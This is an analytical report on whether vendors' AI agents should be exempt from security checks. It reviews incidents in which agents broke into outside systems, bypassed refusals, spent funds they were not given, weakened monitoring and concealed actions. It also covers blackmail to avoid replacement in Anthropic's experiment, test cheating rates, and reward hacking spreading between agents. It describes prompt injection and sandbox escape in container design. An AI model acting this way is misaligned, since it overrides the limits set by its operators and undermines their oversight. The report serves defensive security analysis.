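Some risk remains. A person who uses Replit because they can't program may approve a database change without understanding it. The read-only copy protects live data from deletion, but an agent misled by an injected instruction could still read customers' records and perhaps pass them on. The rule covers only the production database that Replit manages. If a user connects the app to an outside database, the agent's access there presumably depends on the credentials the user supplied. SaaStr also said the changes still didn't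 enforce a freeze on the code itself.

### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI's cases mostly involve models in training or evaluation, before the public could use them. The agents ran on OpenAI's infrastructure, but some got into other people's systems. In July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI published a report on the breach in August. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) says that OpenAI's agents had also broken into the company's own systems during internal tests, and that some had escaped restricted test environments, worked together and tried to conceal what they did.

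OpenAI published six more cases on 16 September and promised to disclose such incidents more systematically. The cases included attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A month later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on the company's disclosure page. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

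In one case that OpenAI marked "critical", a model working on a research task requested data from a government website and was refused. It then bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, included several passages about whether this was ethical. In another case, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found details of a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and used the wallet to make a payment its task required. Its chain of thought addressed whether it had permission, then described the money as "effectively abandoned".

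The chains of thought show that these models had processed the possibility that they lacked permission, which makes a simple misreading unlikely, although a chain of thought may not fully explain how a model reaches a decision. The hospital case arose from an ordinary request for information, unlike experiments designed to provoke misconduct.

OpenAI's checking was also unreliable. A second model, which graded the hospital task automatically, marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who explains that if the grader misses the cheating, training rewards it and the model becomes more likely to cheat next time. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. A vendor can usually test its own agent more thoroughly than an outsider's, but that advantage shrinks if its tests reward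 the behaviour they are supposed to catch.

The agents' access to the live internet was an excessive permission in these cases. OpenAI has since blocked it during training and evaluation, which would have stopped both the hospital download and the payment from the wallet. But an agent sold to book flights or fill in forms can't work offline, so it needs narrower limits, such as a user's approval for every payment.

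### The Medicare portal

In the best-documented case, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of a public model was asked to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026 it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

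The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, personal information or login details. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that nobody believed at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might have been affected.

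OpenAI took almost three months to tell anyone in Australia:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
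| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

Albanese said the delay had been "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The Australian government accounts for some of it, but OpenAI accounts for the first 83 days. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently had no record of the breach, and for at least 29 it knew but had not told the agency. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, but no technical limit on the agent would have shortened the second, which was a matter of company policy.

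The request to research medical spending was broad, but it did not call for breaking into a server. The evidence that the agent acted against a known restriction is weaker than in the hospital case, because the agent got in through a flaw rather than by working around the same site's refusal. However, the failed attempt at the Institute just beforehand suggests that a lack of authorisation would not stop it.

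Excessive access is again the clearest cause, but a list of approved websites might not have helped here. A sensible list for research on medical spending could well include Medicare's statistics portal, and the agent sent its commands through a public page. Giving the agent saved copies of published statistics, with no connection to the live site, would have prevented the breach. Services Australia's server also had a flaw that a human attacker could have found.

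### Warnings that didn't stop the agents

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that OpenAI staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and others accessing the internet without permission.

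OpenAI had an alert and people to act on it, but the agents kept running. A network block would not have depended on those people's judgement of how serious the alert was. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two recent cases.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The agent doesn't wait for the review, so it could complete a deletion before the monitor reacts. The guide warns that monitoring can miss problems and recommends keeping human approval for consequential actions.

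Companies run tests to find and fix such behaviour, so the test runs don't show that ChatGPT behaves like the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. But OpenAI also had trouble when its staff used a new model for real work. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI halted a limited internal rollout of a model built for long, open-ended tasks after the model took actions that users had not authorised. Earlier models had tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one kept probing. OpenAI added tests based on the incidents, changed the model and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring restricted access.

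This weakens the argument that a vendor can exempt an agent it has vetted. A new model may be better at long tasks because it keeps trying after a setback, and a blocked request is a setback. A host that relaxed its checks because an earlier agent respected them would have to test whether each new model does too.

### Nineteen cases out of how many?

None of these incidents gives a failure rate. Dividing OpenAI's 19 cases by the "billions" of training and evaluation runs it reviewed would mean very little, because the 19 are only the cases that OpenAI both found and published. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early October that more would follow, though none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Many of the runs may also have given the model no opportunity to break into anything.

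There isn't even a rough total of the jobs that Kiro and Replit's agent finished without trouble. Counting press reports would be worse, because many describe the same event. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, lists articles from The Verge, Engadget and Gizmodo about the same AWS interruption. A useful failure rate would require the number of comparable tasks, the permissions the agents held, and some measure of how thoroughly anyone had looked for failures.

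## Insider-threat practice applied to AI models

Employers have long had to decide how far to trust people they have already vetted. A bank checks a new cashier's references and criminal record, and still counts the till every evening. Exempting a vendor's own agent from further checks because the vendor has vetted it is like skipping the evening count. One way to test the argument for that exemption is to look at employers' experience with staff. Another is to run AI models through the same situations many times and count the runs where nothing went wrong, a figure that is missing for the incidents at Amazon, Replit and OpenAI.

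### Malicious, careless and compromised insiders

The usual definition of an insider comes from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University that has studied insider cases since 2001. An insider is anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's critical assets. The *Common Sense Guide*, CERT's handbook for employers (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), defines an insider threat as the potential for such a person to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation. The definition depends on access, so it still covers people who have passed a background check.

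Security teams commonly distinguish malicious, careless and compromised insiders. A malicious insider might take the customer list to a competitor, while a careless one might email it to the wrong address. A compromised insider is someone an outsider has tricked or whose account an outsider has taken over, perhaps through a phone call from a fake help desk or a stolen password.

Agents can fail in similar ways. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot resembled a compromised employee because a stranger directed it by email. Kiro's deletion of a live environment looks more like carelessness. The OpenAI agent that got around a website's refusal is closer to a malicious insider, though it was pursuing its task and there is no sign that it aimed to hurt anyone.

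An employer rarely knows in advance which kind of failure to expect, so it relies on controls that help with all of them. Separation of duties divides a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details can't also approve payments to that supplier. Two-person approval requires two people for the same step, as when a colleague has to confirm a command before it runs on a live system. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a version of this for computers in 1975. They reasoned that if a lock needs two keys held by different people, a single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to open it.

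CERT's handbook recommends separation of duties and least privilege for the whole workforce. It recommends stricter controls for administrators and other privileged users because they can do more damage, even though they are often the people an employer has vetted most carefully.

### How often insiders cause breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. Insiders played a part in 12% of them, down from 18% the year before. Many of the insider cases were mistakes or ill-judged shortcuts.

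Verizon counts deliberate misuse of access separately. It found 766 such breaches, just under 4% of the total. The motive was convenience in 60% of them, as when someone emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Money was the motive in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. Most of these employees therefore broke the rules to get something done more easily, much like an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut.

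These figures are shares of the breaches that almost a hundred contributing organisations found and passed on, so they do not give the chance that a vetted employee will cause a breach. Verizon attributes some of the recent fall in misuse to changes in who contributes and what they can detect. Insiders who copy files they are allowed to open are hard to notice. The insiders' share also falls whenever outsiders attack more, even if insiders behave no better. The 2026 edition had more breaches than any before it.

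The sample also can't show what vetted people would do without restrictions, because employers generally restrict their staff to some degree. This problem matters more for the question of exemption, because a vendor that cited the 12% as a reason to drop checks on trusted software would be relying on a number that checks had helped keep low.

### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden was a contractor with a top-secret clearance who worked on the computer systems of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, an NSA contractor in Hawaii took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Newspapers began publishing some of the documents in June 2013. Snowden used access that the agency had given him after vetting him.

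Snowden was one of about 1,000 system administrators at the NSA, according to a figure its director, General Keith Alexander, gave Congress (The Washington Times, 2013). According to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013), Alexander said that Snowden had "betrayed the trust and confidence we had in him", and he announced a "two-man rule" and closer tracking of what administrators did and took.

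The NSA drew up 40 measures, and by June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 were complete. The Inspector General then audited seven of them, all concerned with privileged access, and published the results in August 2016. The NSA had fully carried out two of the seven, having designed a new system that gave administrators different levels of access for different jobs and counted its administrators. It had partly carried out two more, two-person control over data centres and a stronger login for administrators. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

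The other three measures had failed. The NSA had not fully installed technology to monitor privileged users, and it had not reduced the number of those users or of the people allowed to move data on removable media. Before the leak, it didn't know how many privileged users it had. Its first count came from a manually kept spreadsheet that it later could not produce. It withdrew access from some users, made them reapply, and reported the result as a reduction, but the number kept rising afterward. The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after a serious breach and that no single measure could remove the threat, which is fair but only a partial answer.

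The NSA tried to limit what a vetted person could do alone, rather than relying on better background checks alone. The audit also suggests that access is hard to take back once people's work depends on it, even for an agency with strong reasons to do so. A vendor that plans to exempt its agent now and tighten the rules after the first serious incident may have the same difficulty, as Microsoft has with automatic elevation in Windows.

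The two-person rule that the auditors examined controlled who could enter a room, but an administrator who works over the network doesn't need to enter it. Amazon's peer review of production access may have the same weakness.

### Sixteen models in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment that applied the idea of an insider threat to AI models. It placed 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, in fictional companies. Each model had a harmless business goal, could read sensitive information and could send emails without asking anyone.

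The researchers then gave the model a reason to act against its employer. In some runs the company planned to replace it with a newer model. In others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. In an earlier version of the blackmail test, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment* from Anthropic's documentation of Claude 4, the model found emails implying that it would soon be shut down, and others implying that the engineer in charge of the shutdown was having an affair.

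Leading models that faced both a conflict of goals and a threat of replacement resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs, according to VentureBeat. In control runs with neither pressure, blackmail almost disappeared, so access to the compromising emails was not enough to produce it. In another scenario, where models could leak confidential blueprints to a competitor, every model did so at least some of the time, though rates varied widely.

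Anthropic largely accepted the objection that its scenarios were contrived. It had deliberately closed off the ethical ways for a model to reach its goal, and it found that models generally preferred those ways when they were available. It knew of no case of blackmail by a model in real use. Few assistants will work in an office where blackmail is the only alternative to failure and the material for it is in the inbox. The percentages therefore don't predict how often an assistant would blackmail someone in practice.

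The artificiality of the scenario may also have affected the models' behaviour, since a model can recognise a test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The researchers did not assign those beliefs, so the difference may have another cause. But if recognising a test does make a model behave better, vetting will make the model look safer before release than it is afterwards.

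The study establishes only that, in mid-2025, no major developer's safety training reliably stopped its models from acting against the organisation that deployed them, though all 16 models tested are now old.

### Newer models and ordinary cheating

Several tests in 2026 gave models a task and some rules instead of threatening them with shutdown, and counted how often the models broke the rules to finish the task. Comparing these rates with the blackmail rates can't show whether models' behavior improved or declined, because the newer tests measure a different and milder kind of misconduct. But the newer rates are more useful for judging an assistant, because most of its work consists of tasks with rules.

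The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, counting any action that was outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden. The institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found such behaviour in all of its capability evaluations. Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology news site, gave the rates for the five models in the hacking tests: 14.1% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

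The models were supposed to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. Some searched the internet for published answers, attacked machines that were not part of the task, or probed the testing software. In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute and set off a security alert.

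The institute had trouble detecting some of the cheating afterwards. Models often failed to admit it when researchers questioned them, and described it as wrong less than half the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Researchers also missed some cases when they read the models' chains of thought. The institute does not conclude that the models intended to deceive anyone, and it thinks the amount of cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

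A hacking test may overstate the problem, since the model's task is to find an overlooked way in. An assistant that books meeting rooms has less reason to probe the server it runs on. Tests on ordinary tasks are a better guide, and they have produced some much lower rates and one much higher rate.

### One developer, very different models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using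 and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's worst result in the table (62.8%) is almost eight times its best (8.0%). Anthropic's two models also differ by a factor of more than three, although one appears from its name to be a minor update of the other. Small gaps mean little because the estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap as large as Google's, though a different choice of scenarios could well change both of its numbers. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for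 the public ones itself.

The developer's name carries some information, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. But it is an inconsistent guide. In the UK institute's tests in July, both Claude models cheated less than all three OpenAI models, whereas OpenAI's newer models lead Gray Swan's list. The tests and the models were different. A developer's reputation is hard to rely on because it comes from earlier models doing other things.

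The ranking also changes with the kind of failure. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection. In insider-threat terms, they were comparatively hard to compromise but more likely than OpenAI's or Anthropic's newest models to break the rules unprompted. A vendor's claim to have vetted its agent is therefore of little use unless it specifies which kinds of failure the vendor checked for.

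A host that exempts agents based on their maker ignores all this. The vendor's signature is equally valid whichever model the agent uses, and the vendor can replace that model, perhaps with a cheaper one, without changing the agent's name. If Google exempted its own agents on one of its platforms, an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash would skip checks that a rival's agent running GPT-6.2 Astra had to pass. Google presumably tested Gemini 3.8 Flash before releasing it, but the host can't infer much about the results from the fact that testing took place.

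A vendor could propose exempting only a particular version that had done well in its tests. That is a better proposal, but it bases the exemption on test results rather than on who made the agent. A third-party agent with the same model and the same results would have an equal claim, and the exemption would have to end with the next update. Even a version with a good score would still need checks. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, an assistant would cheat on about eight jobs in every 1,000 if the benchmark reflected real work.

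### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

In some ways a developer can vet a model far better than an employer can vet a person. It can put the same model through thousands of situations, including temptations that would be wrong for an employer to set up for its staff, and record every action. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and individually audited 1,518 records of what they did. A developer can also correct a fault in every copy at once, whereas an employer has to train people one by one.

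These advantages make a developer's vetting more valuable than a job interview, but they are a weaker reason to drop the host's checks. Everything a deployed agent does can be recorded only if its requests pass through something that can record them, and an agent that bypasses the host's checks may also bypass its records.

Two-person approval gives less protection when the second reviewer is a copy of the first. Suppose a reviewer misses one harmful change in ten. Adding a second reviewer who is equally fallible but makes mistakes independently would lower the miss rate to about one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1), but adding a copy with the same blind spot would leave it close to one in ten. Human colleagues share some blind spots too, but they don't all come from one training run. An agent's work therefore needs a reviewer that makes different mistakes, such as a person, another developer's model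 or a fixed rule in code. Google's critic for its Chrome agent is a second Gemini model, so its main protection is that it never receives the web page's text.

Agents that work together can also copy each other's faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The habit carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

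In Vaid's experiments, a rejected cheat served more as a suggestion to other agents than as a warning, whereas a company that dismisses a dishonest employee usually expects this to deter the others. A host that catches one agent breaking a rule should therefore also keep the record of how it did so from the other agents, which it can do only if it controls what they read.

Agents also act quickly. Snowden's copying went on for about nine months, long enough for the NSA to notice, though it didn't. By Faisal's account, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in the July attack on Hugging Face. Many checks on employees, such as audits and expense reviews, happen afterwards, and they work tolerably well because one person can do only so much in a week. Security for agents has to rely more on limits that apply before an action takes effect.

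Deterrence is the hardest part of the comparison to judge. People who might steal from an employer risk losing their job, their reputation and possibly their liberty. A model has no career to lose, but warnings do change its behaviour. Kouremetis found that a few sentences in the prompt, listing forbidden behaviour and threatening automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, four cheated more than without the warning, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system.

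A model that does respond to the risk of getting caught is not reassuring either. *Why do models task game*, a 2026 study on the Alignment Forum, found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed its task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability. Such a model's good behaviour in closely supervised tests is weak evidence of how it will behave on a job where the vendor has told the host to exempt it from monitoring.

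Employers relax some checks on people who have proved themselves, partly because of their record and partly because constant suspicion insults good people and drives them away. CERT's handbook recommends positive incentives alongside its controls. A vendor doesn't have to worry that its agent will resign over a permission check. An employee with ten years of good conduct is also still the same person, whereas a vendor may replace its agent's model several times a year under the same name, and the new model may behave differently.

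A host can still use vetting to set an agent's permissions. It could give wider default permissions to a model version that has done well in relevant tests, require approval more often for one that has done badly, and reconsider both settings when the model changes. It could apply the same standard to a third-party agent whose developer lets outsiders test it. The host can make all of these decisions within a permission policy, without exempting any agent from it.

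## Windows 11: separate accounts and containers for agents

In October 2025 Microsoft announced Copilot Actions, a Windows 11 agent with its own permission policy. It operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling, but it uses a separate account and desktop from the user's, much as a second person on the same PC would. Microsoft designed this arrangement for other companies' agents too, so it is the clearest case of a vendor putting its own agent under checks meant for all agents. Fourteen months later the checks are still mostly optional, and it is uncertain whether Microsoft's main assistant uses them.

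### One task in Copilot Actions

Suppose someone wants Copilot Actions to sort the invoices in their Documents folder. An administrator first has to turn on a setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default. According to Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), this turns it on for every user of the PC. The user then selects "Take Action" in the Copilot app, attaches the folder and describes the job. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025), which announced the feature's release to volunteer testers outside the European Economic Area, says Copilot takes a few moments to create a desktop before it starts.

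That desktop belongs to a standard account, without administrator rights, that Windows creates for the agent. The account runs in its own session, as a second person's would if they signed in while the first person's programs stayed open. The agent can open programs and see its own screen, but it has only limited access to what the user is doing. Microsoft calls this an agent workspace, and chose a session because it is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine. In early versions, Windows could warn that "someone else is still using this PC" if the user tried to shut it down during a task.

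The agent's account can't open most of the user's profile, where Windows keeps a person's files and their programs' private data. The exceptions are six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, once the setting was on, an agent that needed files could read and change everything in all six, and the only way to withdraw that access was to turn the setting off. In December 2025 Microsoft let users choose, for each agent, whether Windows should always allow access, ask every time (the default) or never allow it.

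The choice covers all six folders together, so a user who wants help with invoices also gives the agent access to their photos and downloads. Attaching one folder directs the agent to work there, but Microsoft doesn't describe this as blocking access to the other five. The agent can also use any program or folder available to all accounts on the PC.

During the task, the user can watch the agent, take over from it or review what it has done. Windows attributes the work to the agent's account, so administrators can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, as NIST recommends. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) said administrators would be able to follow agents' actions with their usual event-log tools. Microsoft mentions a log that reveals tampering only in its principles, as something Windows "should" be able to provide.

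### What Windows enforces

Some of these protections hold whatever the model does, while others work only if the agent behaves as intended:

| Part of the task | Enforced by Windows | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent can't open the rest of the user's profile without permission | Keeping to the invoices once it has access to the six folders |
| Screen | The agent works on its own desktop | Clicking on the right things there |
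| Changes to the PC | A standard account lacks administrator rights | Making sensible changes within its own rights |
| Sensitive steps | Permission to open the folders | Recognising other sensitive steps and asking first |
| Record | Actions appear under the agent's account | Explaining accurately what it did and why |

The approval of sensitive steps is the weakest of these protections. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) states that Copilot Actions "may request" further approval when a step is sensitive or a decision important. Windows can stop the agent from opening a folder, but it can't detect that a particular click will send an email, so the model has to identify the step as sensitive and request approval. It may fail to do so if it has just started following an instruction hidden in an invoice.

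If that happened, the separate account would still prevent some of the damage. The agent could not read the passwords saved in the user's browser, because the browser keeps them in a part of the user's profile that is closed to the agent, and it could not install software that needs administrator rights. But it could open a tax return in the Documents folder and try to upload it through its own browser. The limits Microsoft describes for Copilot Actions cover files, programs and the desktop, but not the internet addresses the agent may contact. The attack would resemble EchoLeak, in which Copilot misused access it had been given.

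This design addresses the argument that some functions need deep access. Copilot Actions can read the screen and operate programs, but only on its own desktop, so it can't see a bank statement or click in an email the user has open. However, the agent presumably starts without the user's existing sign-ins to websites and programs, so some jobs will require signing in again, though sorting files or converting documents won't.

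Microsoft also confined its own agent, even though it controls Windows. Its principles describe agents as open to attack like any other software and require that they be containable. Microsoft promised to fix vulnerabilities in the security boundaries around the workspace under its usual criteria, a promise it had declined to make for User Account Control. Under the same principles, an agent can't have more rights than the user who started it and can never have administrator rights.

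### A warning that leaves the user to judge

Microsoft warns on the same support page that prompt injection could make an agent leak data or install malware. It recommends reading the page and understanding the security implications before enabling an agent. SecurityWeek, in *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature*, took this to mean that only people who understand the implications should turn it on.

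This leaves users to judge a risk that Microsoft is much better placed to measure. The warning doesn't include a success rate for such attacks or identify the jobs in which they are most likely. A user can understand that a hidden instruction might mislead the agent and still have no idea whether to expect it once in ten suspicious documents or once in a million. One administrator's decision also applies to everyone who uses the PC, including family members or colleagues who have never seen the warning, although each agent should now ask before it opens their folders.

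In Microsoft's defence, the feature was an experiment for volunteers, was off by default, and came with a frank warning. Microsoft also said it would add controls before a general release, including a choice of folder access for each agent. But this defence depends on the audience being small. If an agent comes with every PC, most of its users will not have studied prompt injection, and the default settings will have to protect them.

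### What the signature decides

Microsoft requires agents that integrate with Windows to be signed by a trusted source, which can be another company. An agent's access to the user's folders depends on its own account's permissions and the user's consent, even if Microsoft signed it. In Windows 7, by contrast, Microsoft's signature let a program gain more rights without a prompt.

The signature also lets Windows reject an agent's certificate, and antivirus software block the agent, if it turns out to be malicious or badly made. This helps only after someone has noticed the problem. It is also poorly suited to prompt injection, because if one email misled a legitimate agent, blocking that agent would take it away from every user. Microsoft would also have to decide when its own agent had behaved badly enough to be blocked, which is awkward because Microsoft sells the agent.

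Microsoft applies a similar rule to agent connectors, the programs that link agents to apps and system tools through the Model Context Protocol. Under the default policy Microsoft described in November 2025, a connector must be signed, declare the capabilities it needs and let Windows contain it, for instance by running it under an agent's account. An intermediary in Windows handles consent and logs the requests. Developers can relax these checks for testing by turning on developer mode, and an organisation's administrators can choose a looser policy for groups of machines.

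Neither rule applies to every program that uses a language model. A developer can write an ordinary Windows program that calls a model and acts on the answers without using the workspace or the connectors. That program runs with the rights of whoever started it, as Windows programs generally do.

### Three strengths of container

The workspace suits an agent that works by clicking around a desktop, but many agents mostly write and run code. In June 2026, Microsoft announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) for these agents, a set of tools that developers can build into them. The developer lists the files and internet addresses that the agent needs, and Windows enforces the list while the agent runs. The limits on internet addresses fill one of the gaps in Copilot Actions.

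MXC became generally available in October. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's blog post about the release, gives the reason for it: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." In the post's example, a coding agent updating a website needs to read the live server's configuration to see how the site works. It may conclude that changing the configuration is the quickest way to finish, but that could break the site. An MXC policy can block the change whatever the model decides, because the agent can't edit the policy. Amazon's Kiro had no such limit when it deleted a live environment.

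Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) sets out several ways to contain an agent on the PC, of which three matter most on Windows itself:

- Process isolation confines a program within the user's own session. It starts quickly and uses few resources, so it suits a coding agent that runs many small pieces of code.
- Session isolation gives the agent its own account and session, as Copilot Actions has. This keeps it away from the user's clipboard, windows, keyboard and mouse. The release planned in June supported only sessions without an interactive desktop, so it would not have suited an agent that works by clicking.
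- A micro-VM is a small virtual machine with its own copy of the operating system's core. Microsoft had this on its roadmap in June. In October virtual machines were still a future option for MXC, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*.

The types of isolation differ in strength mainly because of what the agent shares with the rest of the PC. With process or session isolation, the agent uses the same Windows core as the user's programs, so a serious flaw in that core could let it escape. Session isolation is better than process isolation at stopping an agent from imitating the user's windows or reading the clipboard. In a micro-VM, the agent has its own copy of the core, and even if it took over that copy, it would still need a flaw in the hypervisor, the layer that keeps virtual machines apart, to escape. A hypervisor can be much smaller than a whole operating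 system, so it comes closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse and test the checker completely.

Microsoft says one reason to develop micro-VMs is that models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. There are also many flaws to find. Microsoft fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its regular November update, compared with fewer than 100 in March, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026). Not all of these would have helped an agent escape, and each fix makes escape harder. But many of the flaws fixed in November were presumably already there in March, when nobody had reported them.

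A container needs to be strong enough to hold the model inside it, whoever made the agent. The current Copilot app lets people choose between leading AI models, according to *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app*, an October 2026 tutorial on a Windows forum. Microsoft's agent and a rival's may therefore contain the same model, with the same ability to escape.

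An organisation that wants more separation can already run agents on PCs in Microsoft's cloud through Windows 365 for Agents, which was generally available by June. A compromised agent would then damage a disposable machine instead of an employee's laptop, but it could still misuse anything the organisation lets it access. Limiting the agent to a short list of files and network addresses reduces that risk more than stronger isolation does.

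### Who uses the containers

GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent from Microsoft-owned GitHub, was among the early adopters of MXC. It uses process isolation to limit what model-generated code can do. OpenClaw and NVIDIA's OpenShell, a package for running agents that work continuously, also adopted MXC around the June announcement.

By October, Millward also named OpenAI's Codex, Replit, LM Studio and Unsloth AI among the products that supported MXC. Anthropic's Claude Code, Perplexity, Manus and several others were due to follow. Most of these products are third-party agents or tools, and they have access to the same technology as GitHub Copilot, so in this respect Microsoft has treated its own coding agent the same as its rivals'.

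But two products that both support MXC could differ greatly in their access to the user's files, because a developer may contain the whole agent, only its plug-ins, or only the code that the model writes. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an arrangement in which a coding agent runs in the user's session, while its tools and generated code "can" run in containers. Any tools the developer leaves outside the containers keep the user's access.

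Developers can also decline to use MXC. Claude Code, for example, already ran on Windows when its support for MXC was still only expected. So Windows has most of the parts needed for uniform mediation of agents but doesn't apply it. No rule exempts Microsoft's own agents, but any developer's agent can run as an ordinary program with the user's rights. This is fair to Microsoft's competitors, but it does little to protect users when an agent's developer hasn't added containment.

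Organisations can impose limits on the agents their staff use, while someone with a PC at home usually has no administrator to do this for them. In June Microsoft described how Intune, its service for managing company PCs, could require agents to run in MXC with rules about files. In October the Intune policies were still due "soon". At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft presented controls that let administrators find 60 kinds of agent on employees' PCs and restrict the unapproved ones. ThreatRoundup lists GitHub Copilot among them, alongside Claude Code and Codex, so administrators can find and restrict a Microsoft product too if they haven't approved it.

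### Where Copilot itself runs

Copilot Actions, the agent the workspace was built to contain, may no longer exist in its original form. It was an experiment in Copilot Labs, and Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* says that Labs and its experiments go away "in their current form" when a user's account moves to the new Copilot app. Those moves began in August 2026, and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft is finally ending the Copilot app mess* gave mid-September as the start of the app's wider release on Windows.

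The new app includes Copilot Cowork, which creates documents, sends email, schedules meetings and manages files. By default it asks permission before certain actions, including writing files. The user can let it take some actions automatically, such as opening browser tabs, taking screenshots and using web pages. It always asks or hands control back for others, including making payments, messaging other people and deleting files. This is a firmer commitment than the "may request" wording for Copilot Actions, and it lets the user focus on the steps that are hardest to undo.

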